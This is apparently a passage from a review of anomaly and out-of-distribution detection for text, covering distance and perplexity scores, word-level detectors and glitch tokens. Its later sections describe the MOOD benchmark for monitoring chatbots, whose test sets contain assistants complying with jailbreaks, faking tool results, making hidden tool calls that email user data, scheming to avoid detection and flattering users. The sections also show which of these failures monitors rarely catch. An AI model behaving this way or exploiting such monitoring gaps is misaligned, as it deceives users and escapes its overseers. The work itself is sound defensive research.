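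Such a mistake is unlikely to explain Saghir's reversals. Saghir's reference samples contained only normal texts, and a labelled classifier can usually separate a class almost perfectly if the model has been trained on it. The labelled classifier for hateful tweets reached only 64.4%. Balachandran's corrected tests also partly support Li and colleagues. Across 19 settings, labelled classifiers reached 87% to 100%, and no detector fitted only to normal data matched them.

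Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025) found in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* that the reliability of the Mahalanobis distance varies widely between image models, but that much of this variation correlates with properties of the normal data alone. Using those properties to choose how strongly to even out the lengths of the vectors typically worked better than a fixed rescaling. On Civil Comments, rescaling Saghir's feature vectors to length 1 raised the AUROC from 46.7% to 52.1%, which is still not clearly above chance.

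### Failures that distance avoids or shares

Saghir also compared perplexity with a nearest-neighbour score based on averaged final-layer vectors. Saghir matched the texts for length and computed both scores using Qwen3-0.6B without fine-tuning.

| Reference → OOD | Perplexity AUROC (%) | Nearest-neighbour AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text messages → spam | 29.8 | 92.5 |
| World news → sports news | 53.9 | 92.4 |
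| Ordinary tweets → hateful tweets | 55.6 | 53.0 |
| Ordinary prompts → jailbreaks | 76.0 | 68.4 |
| Non-toxic → toxic chatbot messages | 59.1 | 33.6 |

Spam is probably more formulaic than private messages, so the model predicts it more easily and perplexity ranks it as more normal. Distance avoids this error because a predictable text can still have an unusual vector. The same applies to memorised licences and stock summaries such as the copyright line. On toxic messages, however, distance is the measure that ranks the groups in the wrong order.

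The Mahalanobis distance has a closer connection to likelihood than it may seem. If p is the bell curve with the reference mean and covariance, then

−ln p(z) = ½ D²(z) + constant

Ranking texts by D² therefore gives the same order as ranking their vectors by surprisal under that bell curve. Groups whose vectors vary little around a centre close to the curve's own tend to get low values of both. Nalisnick and colleagues gave the same explanation for why image models assigned high likelihood to pictures of house numbers.

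The score also has the same problem with typicality. A text exactly at the mean would get a D² of 0, the most normal score possible, even if hardly any normal texts lie there. Saghir tried flagging texts whose distances are rare among normal texts, whether large or small. This raised the AUROC on Civil Comments from 46.8% to 50.2% but lowered it on spam from 83.1% to 69.1%.

None of these studies tested distance on the repetitive challenge sets where perplexity failed. Copying a whole review five times might leave the average of its token vectors almost unchanged. Distance would then rate the two versions as about equally normal, so it wouldn't flag the repetition. Averaging can also hide a single strange word in a long text.

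## Unusual words in ordinary sentences

A hospital discharge note might read, "Type 2 diabetes, well controlled. Continue metoprolol 500 mg twice daily with meals." The note is routine except that the writer typed metoprolol, a blood pressure drug, when they meant metformin, a diabetes drug. A system trained on hospital notes might also receive the message "A table for four by the window at eight, please." Every word in this message is correct and could occur in a hospital note, but the system was never trained on restaurant bookings.

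These examples belong to different tasks. A text-level detector gives each text one score and should flag the booking, while a word-level detector scores each word and should flag "metoprolol". Solving one task doesn't solve the other. The booking contains no faulty word, and changing any single word would still leave a booking. The note may be more typical in topic, style and average surprisal than many correct notes.

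Cao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Token-Level Text Anomaly Detection*, build both cases into their definition. A text is anomalous if it contains at least one anomalous token, or if its overall representation deviates from those of normal texts. (Their "tokens" are whole words, so this section calls their task word-level.)

Even a model that understands every word can struggle to find a text that doesn't belong. In *Can LLMs Find a Needle in a Haystack?*, Barrett, Bajaj and Kingan (2025) gave three chatbot models from 2024 a sample of 500 texts and asked which ones didn't fit. Four of the text collections mixed a few posts about operating systems or windowing software with posts about PC and Mac hardware. On these, the AUROCs were between 49.4% and 51.6%, no better than chance. When the prompt named the normal and unusual topics, two of the same models reached 90.4% to 97.3%. These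 two could recognise the topics, but without that prompt they did not treat a change of topic as the anomaly to look for. In one case, the model focused on a currency mentioned in the text. Newer models may do better.

### Improbable words and strange words

Surprisal, the obvious score at word level, is high for any word that fills a place where no word is probable. In "I was born in …, a small village", thousands of names could fill the gap, and even a perfect model would give each a low probability. In "I was born in New … City", almost any word other than "York" would be strange. Graliński, Staruch and Jurkiewicz (2024) use these sentences in *Oddballness* to argue that a detector should compare a word's probability with those of its alternatives.

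They call their measure oddballness. For a word with probability pᵢ, it adds up how far every more probable word exceeds it:

ξ(pᵢ) = Σⱼ max(0, pⱼ − pᵢ)

Suppose that only three words could come next, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05:

| Probability | Calculation | Oddballness | Surprisal (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | no word is more probable | 0 | 0.36 |
| 0.25 | 0.7 − 0.25 | 0.45 | 1.39 |
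| 0.05 | (0.7 − 0.05) + (0.25 − 0.05) | 0.85 | 3.00 |

The measure runs from 0 to 1. The most probable word always scores 0, however improbable it is, and an impossible word scores 1.

If 10,000 villages are equally likely, each has a probability of 0.0001 and a surprisal of 9.2 nats, but an oddballness of 0. In the other sentence, "York" might have a probability of 0.95, with the rest spread evenly over 500 words. Each of those words has the same probability and surprisal as each village, but an oddballness of 0.95.

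Real villages are not equally likely birthplaces, which weakens the example. If the second most common birthplace is half as probable as the first, the third is a third as probable, and so on down to the 10,000th, the rarest village has an oddballness of 0.90. With a threshold of 0.85, close to the values that Graliński and colleagues use, the detector would flag nearly 5% of truthful answers. Oddballness therefore reduces the problem of rare names but doesn't remove it.

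The example also assumes a model that uses the words on both sides of the gap, such as RoBERTa. A left-to-right model predicts the next word from "I was born in New" alone and may give "Delhi" a fairly high probability. If "City" comes next, the model gives that word a low probability instead, although "Delhi" is the mistake.

Graliński and colleagues tested oddballness on finding errors in English essays by learners. They report F0.5, which combines precision (the share of flagged words that are wrong) and recall (the share of wrong words flagged), giving more weight to precision. With GPT2-XL, the largest GPT-2 model, oddballness scored 40.52 and raw probability 38.86. Taking the higher of the oddballness values from GPT2-XL and a large RoBERTa gave 43.15. Systems trained on labelled errors did much better, scoring up to 72.93, although one from 2016 scored only 41.10.

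The gain over probability was small but consistent. Oddballness did better with all six language models on these essays, and did better again in a further test of Mistral 7B in five languages. The largest differences were in German (36.68 against 31.36) and Czech (46.61 against 41.90). The best thresholds for oddballness also varied less across those languages, from 0.79 to 0.95, while the best probability cutoffs differed by a factor of 50. This stability matters to an operator who has no labelled errors for setting a threshold, although Graliński and colleagues tuned every threshold on labelled errors.

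A larger language model didn't help. The smallest GPT-2 scored 39.19 on the English essays, compared with 38.00 for Mistral 7B. Graliński and colleagues suggest that the models flag clumsy but correct wording, which is common in learners' essays. A stronger model may be better at detecting it.

Both measures also depend on how much information the context provides. In the discharge note, the diabetes, the dose and the meals all suggest metformin. If a model gave metformin a probability of 0.6 and metoprolol 0.001, the oddballness of metoprolol would be at least 0.599. In a note that said only "Continue metoprolol", metoprolol would be one of many plausible drugs, and neither measure would reveal the mistake.

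### Averages dilute and maxima raise false alarms

A system that must decide whether to accept a text needs one score for all of it. Pooling turns the word or token scores into that score, and the simplest method takes their mean. Suppose that token surprisals are independent with a standard deviation of σ, and that a single token is Δ nats more surprising than it should be. In a text of n tokens, the mean rises by Δ/n, while normal means have a standard deviation of σ/√n. If the means follow a bell curve, then

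AUROC = Φ( Δ / (σ · √(2n)) )

With σ = 3 and Δ = 12, the strange token is about 160,000 times less probable than a normal one in its place. The second column below shows how well the mean detects it.

| Tokens in the text | AUROC of the mean | False alarms of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81% | 1% |
| 50 | 66% | 5% |
| 200 | 58% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 54% | 63% |

The last column applies to a detector that flags a text if its most surprising token exceeds a threshold. Such a detector doesn't dilute the strange token, but it gives every normal token a chance to cause a false alarm. If one normal token in 1,000 passes the threshold, the share of normal texts with at least one such token is

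1 − 0.999ⁿ

Limiting false alarms to 5% of 200-token texts requires a threshold that only about one normal token in 3,900 crosses.

Whether the detector catches a strange token depends on how often normal tokens are very surprising. Real surprisals are skewed, with many values near zero and a few very high ones for names, numbers and changes of subject. An exponential distribution has a similar tail. If normal surprisals followed one, the one-in-1,000 threshold would flag only 23% of the 200-token texts with a strange token. If they followed a bell curve with the same standard deviation, it would flag 85% of those texts, compared with 18% of normal ones. Using the mean surprisal instead gives much the same result under both distributions, because averaging many values makes the shape of the tail less important.

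The maximum is also a poor choice when the whole text is slightly unusual. If surprisals are bell-shaped and every token's surprisal in a 200-token text rises by 0.3 nats, the mean has an AUROC of 84% and the maximum about 57%. If a single token's surprisal rises by 12 nats instead, the mean has an AUROC of 58% and the maximum about 92%. A detector that must handle both the restaurant booking and the wrong drug therefore can't rely on the mean or the maximum alone.

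Dilution also matters in practice. Perplexity failed to detect the misspelt inference pairs described earlier, each of which had one wrong word. Long records of assistants using software tools present the same problem.

### Counting the suspicious sentences

A test for a few odd parts among many normal ones falls between using the mean and using the maximum. In *An Information-Theoretic Approach for Detecting Edits in AI-Generated Text*, Kashtan and Kipnis (2023) apply such a test to articles that an AI wrote and a person may have edited, treating the AI writing as the normal text. They compute each sentence's average surprisal and compare it with that of AI-written sentences of the same length. The sentence's p-value is the share of those AI-written sentences that are at least as surprising.

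In an unedited article, p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about 2 in every 100 fall below 0.02. A statistic called Higher Criticism measures the excess of small ones. If p₍ⱼ₎ is the j-th smallest of n p-values, then

HC = maxⱼ √n · ( j/n − p₍ⱼ₎ ) / √( (j/n) · (1 − j/n) )

with j running up to a quarter of n. Suppose that ten sentences in an article of 100 have p-values of 0.02 or just below. For j = 10, the formula gives 10 × 0.08 / 0.3 = 2.67. In an article of similar length that Kashtan and Kipnis tested, a value of 2.67 had a probability of about 1% under their simulation of unedited text. A test based only on the smallest p-value would find nothing, because among 100 sentences at least one value that low is to be expected.

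Kashtan and Kipnis report that Higher Criticism was more accurate than the smallest p-value in all their comparisons on Wikipedia-style articles. They also had a person edit 18 short biographies written by ChatGPT, changing between 10% and 29% of the sentences. With the language model Phi-2 and a 5% significance level, the test flagged 12 of the edited biographies and 3 of the originals. With GPT-2, it flagged 6 of the edited biographies and none of the originals. Every edited version scored higher than its original, so a threshold fitted to this kind of article might have done better.

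The smallest p-value was also limited by the number of normal sentences available for comparison. Most sentence lengths had only around 100, so no p-value could be much below 0.01, but a biography of 60 sentences needs one below about 0.0008 to be significant at the 5% level. A detector based on the maximum score therefore needs a large reference sample, because its threshold lies far out in the tail of the normal scores.

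Higher Criticism also has a theoretical justification. For independent scores that follow bell curves, mathematicians have worked out how strong a few odd scores must be before any test can detect them. A single odd score among n must lie roughly √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the rest, which is 9.8 nats for 200 tokens with a standard deviation of 3 nats. If five of the tokens are odd, about 4.3 nats each is enough. Higher Criticism achieves this limit even when the number of odd scores is unknown. The result is exact only as n grows without bound, so the figures for 200 tokens are a rough guide.

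The method is still not a detector of single wrong words, because it averages within each sentence, which dilutes the effect of the wrong drug name before the test begins. Kashtan and Kipnis also found perplexity ineffective for sentences of about ten tokens or fewer, so they left those sentences out. One could apply the same statistic to the p-values of single tokens, but neighbouring tokens depend on each other more strongly than sentences do.

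### Three detectors that score each word

In 2026, several groups built word-level detectors trained only on normal text. Cao and colleagues created three datasets that label both the anomalous texts and the words that make them anomalous.

- The text-message set has 4,518 messages. In 393 of them, part of the text is gibberish such as "jasdhnjsdb".
- The review set has 1,100 reviews of one restaurant. The 50 negative ones count as anomalous, and labels mark the words of complaint.
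- The grammar set has 270 correct sentences and 30 with mistakes.

The TokenCore detector uses BERT to turn every word of the normal training texts into a vector, and stores these vectors. To score a new text, it measures the distance from each word's vector to the nearest stored one and averages the distances.

Yan, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *SIM*, argue that such a distance can also dilute the signal, because corrupted text may change only a few of a vector's many coordinates. They divide each vector into blocks and train a small network to compare the blocks and distinguish normal word vectors from artificial anomalies. They make each anomaly by moving a normal vector away from its neighbours while keeping it at the same distance from the centre of the data. A text's score is the highest score of any of its words.

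*DiFA* (Qian, Weng and colleagues, 2026) combines two kinds of evidence. One is the form of a word, measured by features such as its length, its share of digits and how its vector relates to those of its neighbours. The other is how badly a network trained on normal text reconstructs the word's vector from its context. DiFA scores both by how rare they are among normal words. It then learns how to weigh them, and how to pool the word scores, by training on normal texts with artificial corruptions.

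The table gives AUROCs in per cent for single words and for whole texts.

| Dataset | TokenCore, words | TokenCore, texts | SIM, words | SIM, texts | DiFA, words | DiFA, texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text messages | 67.9 | 58.6 | 98.4 | 88.5 | 99.2 | 90.7 |
| Reviews | 82.7 | 95.9 | 74.8 | 95.8 | 89.1 | 97.8 |
| Grammar | 63.7 | 65.5 | 72.1 | 70.1 | 87.4 | 73.1 |

Detectors that do better on words don't always do better on whole texts. On reviews, SIM located the words of complaint less well than TokenCore but ranked the reviews equally well. A negative review probably contains several clues, so a detector can miss some and still recognize the review as negative. On text messages, GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model that Yan and colleagues tested for comparison, reached 92.2% for words but only 55.0% for whole messages. Occasional high scores for normal words could explain this gap,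 since they barely affect a ranking of all words but can distort the scores of many messages.

As with rare OOD texts, most flags can be false even at a word-level AUROC of 99%, because so few words are anomalous. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) accounts for this rarity by averaging precision across thresholds. DiFA's AUPRC was 45.8% for words in text messages and 11.6% for those in the grammar set.

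Qian and colleagues also applied several pooling methods to the same word scores, which isolates the effect of pooling. The figures are text-level AUROCs in per cent. "Top few" pools only the highest word scores, and "learned mix" is DiFA's own method.

| Dataset | Mean | Maximum | Top few | Learned mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text messages | 79.7 | 89.5 | 87.1 | 90.7 |
| Reviews | 93.3 | 97.1 | 97.3 | 97.8 |
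| Grammar | 75.8 | 70.6 | 76.9 | 73.1 |

The mean scored almost 10 points lower than the maximum on text messages, as expected from dilution, but 5 points higher on the grammar set. The grammar set has only 30 faulty sentences, so each of its figures has a standard error of about 5 points and the ranking there could easily change. Averaged over the three datasets, the learned mix beat the simple "top few" rule by just 0.1 points.

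The large gains on text messages depend on the artificial anomalies used in training. When Yan and colleagues replaced theirs with random noise, SIM's word-level AUROC on these messages fell from 98.4% to 49.4%. DiFA trains partly on strings with altered characters, which resemble the gibberish in the test. Neither detector needs real anomalies for training, but their designers had to guess what anomalies would look like, and those guesses may not fit other kinds.

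None of the three datasets contains a case like the wrong drug name. A dictionary could find many of the gibberish strings, the words of complaint usually belong to reviews that are negative as a whole, and the grammar errors break rules that hold in any text. Metoprolol is a correctly spelt word that appears in many normal notes, so its vector may well be close to one that TokenCore has stored. Whether it looks strange depends on how strongly BERT's vector for the word reflects the mention of diabetes a few words earlier.

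### Learning which tokens to weigh

Hofmann and colleagues' detector, AP-OOD, learns how much weight to give each token. An invented dataset, in which every text has two tokens and each token is a two-coordinate vector, shows why they consider the mean inadequate. In ID texts, one token lies near (1, 1) and the other near (−1, −1). In OOD texts, they lie near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). The tokens of the two groups are easy to tell apart, but the mean of every text is close to (0, 0), so no detector that uses only the mean can separate the groups.

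Attention pooling replaces the plain mean with a weighted one. For a learned vector w, called a query, token s gets the weight

aₛ = exp( β · wᵀzₛ ) / Σₜ exp( β · wᵀzₜ )

and the pooled vector is the sum of the token vectors multiplied by their weights. The setting β controls how selective the weights are. At β = 0, every token counts equally and the result is the ordinary mean. As β grows, the token that best matches the query gets nearly all the weight.

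Take w = (1, 1) and β = 1. The two tokens of an ID text have products wᵀz of 2 and −2, so their weights are 0.98 and 0.02. The pooled vector then has a product of 1.93 with the query. In an OOD text, both products are 0, and so is the pooled one. The difference that the mean had lost is back. (Hofmann and colleagues use a distance instead of a product in their own version of this example, because it works better with so few coordinates.)

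AP-OOD compares each text's pooled value with the value obtained by pooling all reference tokens as if they were one long text. With M queries, the score is

d² = Σⱼ ( wⱼᵀz̄ⱼ − wⱼᵀμⱼ )²

where z̄ⱼ is the pooled vector of the text for query j and μⱼ is that of the whole reference sample. Training chooses the queries that make this distance small for ID texts, with a penalty that stops them from shrinking to zero. With β = 0 and as many queries as coordinates, the formula reduces to the Mahalanobis distance.

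Attention pooling greatly improved detection for the summariser trained on BBC articles. When the threshold let 95% of BBC articles pass as normal, an average of 4.67% of OOD articles passed across the four OOD collections. The average was 27.84% for the best earlier method, Deep SVDD, which learns to map normal data into a small region, and 39.69% for the Mahalanobis distance. On CNN and the Daily Mail, the hardest of the four collections, attention pooling reached an AUROC of 97.48%, compared with 68.95% for the Mahalanobis distance.

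The gains in translation were much smaller. Using the vectors of the translated output, AP-OOD still missed 70.37% of OOD texts on average, compared with 77.08% for perplexity. On legal texts, AP-OOD's AUROC was only 57.36%, compared with 65.01% for a nearest-neighbour score.

These results show that token-level information helps to recognise an unfamiliar source, but not that it helps to detect a single strange word. Each OOD collection comes entirely from other publishers, forums or chats, and its texts may differ from BBC articles in many places. Even if AP-OOD relies on a few tokens per article, those tokens could recur throughout the collection, for example in a publisher's standard opening. Researchers could test the detection of strange words by changing one word in each of a set of held-out BBC articles and comparing the scores before and after.

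The formula suggests that the effect of a strange word would depend on its product with the query. Suppose that a text has 200 tokens, and that 199 of them have a product of 0 with a query. With β = 1, a strange token with a product of 8 gets 94% of the weight and moves the pooled value to 7.5, whereas it would move the mean by only 0.04. A strange token with a product of 0 gets the same weight as any other and doesn't change the pooled value. One with a product of −8 gets almost no weight, so it moves the pooled value even less than it would move the mean. AP-OOD uses many queries, which makes a match more likely, but it learns them from normal text, and nothing directs them towards a word that normal text doesn't contain.

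### Tokens the model barely knows

Sometimes one token matters because the model never learned its meaning. Developers usually build a tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, before they train the model. A string that is common in the tokenizer's data but rare in the model's training data gets its own token, known as a glitch token. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) attributes glitch tokens to their rarity in pretraining, which prevents stable vectors from forming for them.

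In *AnomaLLMy*, Waligóra (2024) tested GPT-4's vocabulary by asking the model to repeat each token. For most tokens, the model was almost certain of the right answer. Waligóra checked the uncertain cases ten times each and found 413 tokens that the model usually got wrong and 65 that it occasionally got wrong. Many came from programming libraries. Given a short program with a function named "atrigesimal", one of the tokens found, GPT-4 correctly worked out that the program would print 42 but called the function by five different wrong names. Adding a space before the word solved the problem because the tokenizer then split it into three familiar tokens.

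Newer models have the problem too. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked ten open models to repeat, spell and count the characters of every token in their vocabularies. The models failed at least one test on 11.9% to 19.5% of tokens. This definition of failure is broad, since 15% to 29% of the failures involved only the character count. In one example, a model described "fort awesome" as a library of icons but "fortawesome" as a game about building forts.

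Their repair replaces a glitch token with other tokens that spell the same string, leaving the text and the model unchanged. In a test of five models on inputs containing glitch tokens, this raised average accuracy on answering questions, copying text and completing names in code from 45.2% to 67.8%. Because the wording was the same, the original tokens must have caused many of the errors. The repair also lowered the average loss on the 32 tokens after the replaced one by 3.8%. A glitch token can therefore raise the perplexity of the ordinary words that follow it, although this effect is much too small to identify a text.

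A glitch token can be common in a deployment. If it is a function name, for example, it may appear in the operator's normal traffic every day, so a text containing it is in-distribution even though the model misreads it. A detector that compares texts with that traffic has no basis for flagging it.

The operator can instead look for such tokens before any text arrives. *MUTANT* (2025), following a 2024 method, adds a few dummy tokens that never occur in the training data and averages their vectors. Tokens whose vectors are close to this average are probably under-trained too. This method needs access to the model's vectors, while Waligóra's repetition test needs only the probabilities the model returns.

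Checking a text against a list of glitch tokens is simple and involves no dilution, but the list must be short. If one token in 1,000 of ordinary traffic is on it, about 18% of 200-token texts will contain at least one, the same false-alarm rate as for the maximum. It would make more sense to list only tokens that cause serious errors, or to replace them automatically, as Tang and colleagues do.

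## Detectors as monitors of deployed models

A company that runs a chatbot can screen its conversations with a guard model, but guard models do worse on kinds of data they weren't trained on. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained simple classifiers on the internal vectors of four language models to recognise malicious prompts. The AUROC was 8.0 to 16.5 points higher when the test prompts came from the same 18 datasets as the training prompts than when whole datasets were held out. An OOD detector might catch behaviour that a guard model misses, because it needs no examples of that behaviour. In May 2026, Feng and colleagues released MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), a benchmark to measure how much such detectors help.

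### Seven failures kept out of training

The guard model in MOOD learns from 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. Feng and colleagues took the prompts from HH-RLHF, a public collection of requests to chatbots. One language model wrote replies with varying degrees of harmful intent, and another judged how harmful they were. The seven unsafe test sets contain other kinds of failure. Four have unusual prompts:

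- In "jailbreaks", the assistant complies with prompts written to get around its safety rules.
- In "missing tools", it pretends that a tool exists or that a failed call succeeded.
- In "hidden tool calls", it takes actions nobody asked for, such as emailing a user's data, and doesn't mention them.
- In "insecure code", it writes programs with security flaws.

The other three pair ordinary prompts with unusual replies:

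- In "scheming", the assistant's written reasoning contains a harmful plan and a wish to avoid detection.
- In "extreme sycophancy", it flatters the user instead of answering truthfully.
- In "controlling", it steers the user towards harmful actions.

To check that these failures were new, Feng and colleagues had a language model search samples of the training data for each one. It flagged at most 4.0% of each sample, except for controlling replies, where it flagged 7.8%. They attribute most of these matches to errors by the judging model. The guard model also catches controlling replies more often than any other held-out failure, so this failure may be less new than the others.

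The threshold is the score that 1% of 2,160 safe in-distribution conversations exceed, which is about 22 conversations. Recall is the share of an unsafe set above that threshold. To combine a guard model with an OOD detector, Feng and colleagues add their scores:

S(x) = S_guard(x) + λ · S_OOD(x)

They choose the largest λ that doesn't lower recall on unsafe conversations of the familiar kind, so the choice uses no OOD data.

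### Gains on some failures and almost none on others

The table shows recall in per cent for monitors based on Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model from 2024.

| Unsafe test set | Guard model | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 90.8 | 91.1 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 61.1 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| Missing tools | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8 | 0.1 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
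| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 45.7 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9 | 58.6 | 53.8 | 59.9 |
| Controlling | 82.7 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
| Average of all eight | 38.8 | 43.1 | 44.8 | 45.7 |
| Average of the seven held-out sets | 31.3 | 36.3 | 38.1 | 39.2 |

Feng and colleagues report the average over all eight sets, including the in-distribution one. Excluding that set lowers every monitor's average by 6 to 8 points but slightly increases the gain from adding both detectors, from 6.9 to 7.9 points.

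The gain comes almost entirely from jailbreaks, scheming, sycophancy and controlling. Every monitor in the table catches less than 3% of the cases involving missing tools or insecure code. On both, the guard model alone catches less than the 1% that flagging conversations at random would catch. The guard model must rate nearly all the insecure code as safer than the most suspicious ordinary conversations.

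Adding the scores together may contribute to this. Feng and colleagues describe their idea as flagging a conversation if it looks unsafe or unfamiliar, but a very safe guard score can cancel out an unusual distance in the sum. Suppose λ is 0.1 and the threshold is 6. An ordinary conversation with a guard score of −2 and a distance of 60 gets 4. Insecure code with a distance of 90 but a guard score of −5 also gets 4, so the monitor doesn't flag it.

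The Mahalanobis result also depends on which vector the detector uses. The guard model's vector for the last token did best, with an average recall of 44.8% over all eight test sets. The five alternatives, which used averages, maxima or the original pretrained model, reached 39.3% to 40.6%. Feng and colleagues compare these options by recall on the test sets themselves, so if they chose the vector that way, 44.8% is somewhat optimistic.

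Adding both detectors raised the average for all six base models that Feng and colleagues tested, by 0.4 to 7.5 points. With both detectors, a monitor based on a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 36.7%, slightly more than a 32-billion-parameter guard model without detectors (36.0%).

An earlier study of a related problem, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025), tested a wide range of detectors based on models' internal features. Some worked well on particular tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks.

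### Flattery raises the average, but one wrong call doesn't

To see why perplexity helps with only some failures, Feng and colleagues looked at the perplexity of individual tokens. In one sycophantic conversation, a user boasts of having murdered 13 people, and the assistant praises the user's "boldness and decisiveness". The flattery runs through the whole reply, so many of its tokens are improbable, which raises the average perplexity.

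In a conversation from the missing-tools set, a user asks for a pizza, and the assistant's only tool calculates mortgage payments. The assistant calls it anyway, with a loan of $50,000 over 30 years. Very few tokens have high perplexity, and averaging over the whole conversation dilutes them. Copying may reduce the signal further, since the system message already contains the tool's name.

These two examples were chosen to illustrate the explanation, but the recall figures are consistent with it. Perplexity raises recall by 8.7 points on sycophancy and lowers it on both kinds of tool deception. Replacing the average with a maximum is not an obvious remedy, because recall on missing tools and insecure code was 0.0% when Feng and colleagues took the maximum of each coordinate over all tokens before computing the Mahalanobis distance.

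The Mahalanobis detector uses the guard model's internal vectors. In a two-dimensional plot of these vectors, in-distribution conversations lay mostly along one line running from safe to unsafe. The detector brought the largest relative gains in recall on datasets far from that line, such as insecure code. Relative gains can mislead here, because any increase from 0% is infinite in relative terms. For the 32-billion-parameter model in the plot, recall on insecure code rose only from 0.0% to 3.2%, while recall on jailbreaks rose from 32.0% to 54.2%.

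### Two other ways to catch more

An operator could also catch more failures by lowering the guard model's threshold. If the guard model flags 2% of ordinary safe conversations instead of 1%, its average over all eight sets rises from 38.8% to 44.1%, close to the 44.8% it reaches at 1% when combined with the Mahalanobis distance. Feng and colleagues report 56.3% for the combination at 2%, which would be a much larger advantage. But in the same row they give 43.1% for the combination at 1%, instead of the 44.8% in their main results, so the row may contain an error.

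Another option is to train the guard model on more kinds of failure. Feng and colleagues trained it on six of the seven held-out sets and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each set. Average recall on the unseen set was 51.8%, compared with 39.2% for the original guard model with both detectors. Recall on hidden tool calls rose from 2.8% to 40.7%, and on scheming from 37.1% to 81.6%.

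Part of this gain comes from similarities between the sets, such as the two kinds of tool deception. To allow for that, Feng and colleagues also trained separate guard models, each with one extra set, and counted a failure as caught if any of them flagged it. For five of the seven sets, the separate models had about the same recall as training on all the other sets together, or higher. Recall on insecure code remained at 1.9% even with the extra training. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on varied training data alone. But where developers can anticipate a related failure, labelled examples help much more than either OOD detector.

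### The price of flagging the unfamiliar

MOOD's only harmless OOD texts are the safe conversations in Swahili. The guard model alone flags none of them. Adding perplexity makes the monitor flag 10.9%. Adding the Mahalanobis distance instead makes it flag 98.4%, although this version caught only 1.8% of the insecure code.

Suppose a service has 100,000 harmless conversations, 1,000 of them in Swahili, and 100 unsafe ones spread evenly over the seven held-out failures. Each monitor wrongly flags about 990 of the 99,000 harmless conversations that are not in Swahili. The remaining counts follow from the published rates.

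| Monitor | Unsafe conversations caught | Harmless Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 31 | 0 |
| With stated uncertainty | 34 | 11 |
| With perplexity | 36 | 109 |
| With Mahalanobis | 38 | 984 |
| With both perplexity and Mahalanobis | 39 | 978 |

For the second row, Feng and colleagues prompted an instruction-tuned model to rate its certainty about whether the conversation was safe. Perplexity and stated uncertainty require much less computation than the Mahalanobis distance for each extra failure caught. Stated uncertainty is less dependable, though, and lowered average recall for the smallest Qwen model.

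Feng and colleagues then added 20 safe Swahili conversations to the Mahalanobis detector's reference sample. The share of Swahili conversations flagged fell from 98.4% to 7.6%, and average recall stayed at 44.8%. They infer that developers can "very easily remove false positives" once they have checked that an unfamiliar kind of text is harmless.

### Why 20 examples can be enough, and when they aren't

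The geometry of the Mahalanobis distance makes this result plausible. Suppose that Swahili texts differ from the N reference texts by an amount a in one direction, where the reference texts have a standard deviation of s. This direction adds a²/s² to the squared distance. Adding m Swahili texts to the reference raises the variance in that direction to about s² + (m/N) · a², so the contribution becomes

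a² / ( s² + (m/N) · a² )

Swahili's contribution to the squared distance can't exceed N/m, however unusual the language is. With 40,000 reference texts and 20 added examples, the limit is 2,000. If Swahili were 200 standard deviations away, its contribution would fall from 40,000 (200 squared) to about 1,900. Feng and colleagues report typical distances of 50 to 100, or 2,500 to 10,000 when squared, so an extra 1,900 could easily go unnoticed.

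But each unfamiliar kind of text needs its own examples. If the 20 examples were spread across 20 kinds, each differing in its own direction, a kind 200 standard deviations away would have only one example and would still contribute about 20,000, far outside the normal range. Swahili is a convenient test because a whole language probably shifts all its texts in much the same way. Harmless code, legal documents, poetry and unfamiliar tools may each need examples, and some of these vary a lot within themselves.

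MOOD doesn't test any of those. It also has no unsafe Swahili conversations, so the unchanged recall applies only to English. The added examples reduce the distance of all Swahili text, safe or unsafe. The false alarm rate of 7.6% is also still more than seven times the intended rate.

*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, September 2026) tests the same idea on two other kinds of harmless text. The researchers trained detectors on about 206,000 safe examples for each of six language models. They then added to the test two collections absent from the training data, one about completing descriptions of everyday situations and one of ordinary requests for help. False alarms on this new text ranged from 12% to 92%, depending on the model. Adding it lowered the AUROC of the simpler detector to below 50% for three of the six models.

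Their remedy sorts texts into clusters and adjusts the scores in each one, using 1% of the new harmless data and 1% of the unsafe data. The false alarm rate fell to at most 4.1%, and AUROC rose to at least 96.2%. This supports the view that a small sample can correct a known problem. However, the method needs labelled unsafe examples, and the harmless examples came from the same two collections as the test data. An operator would still have to notice each new kind of text and label some of it.

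Ordinary traffic can also differ from the sample that sets the threshold. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested jailbreak detectors with thresholds meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts. They first set the thresholds on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. On harmless prompts from real chatbot users, a detector that compares a language model's internal vectors with those of safe and malicious examples flagged 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on the model. A perplexity score flagged 12.2% to 17.4%. When a threshold is set on only 200 prompts, chance alone could explain a rate of up to about 9%.

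Setting the threshold on real users' prompts brought the first detector's false alarm rate back to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but its average detection rate on Llama 2 fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. MOOD's thresholds come from safe conversations built the same way as its training data, so its 1% false alarm rate may not hold for real users either.

### Safety as closeness to typical text

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) make a bolder claim than Feng and colleagues. In *Trust The Typical*, they argue that a detector can protect a chatbot by learning only what safe prompts look like and treating any significant deviation as a potential threat. Their detector, T3, uses no harmful examples and no guard model. It turns each prompt into vectors with three embedding models, compares them with those of about 40,000 safe prompts, and scores how unusual the results are.

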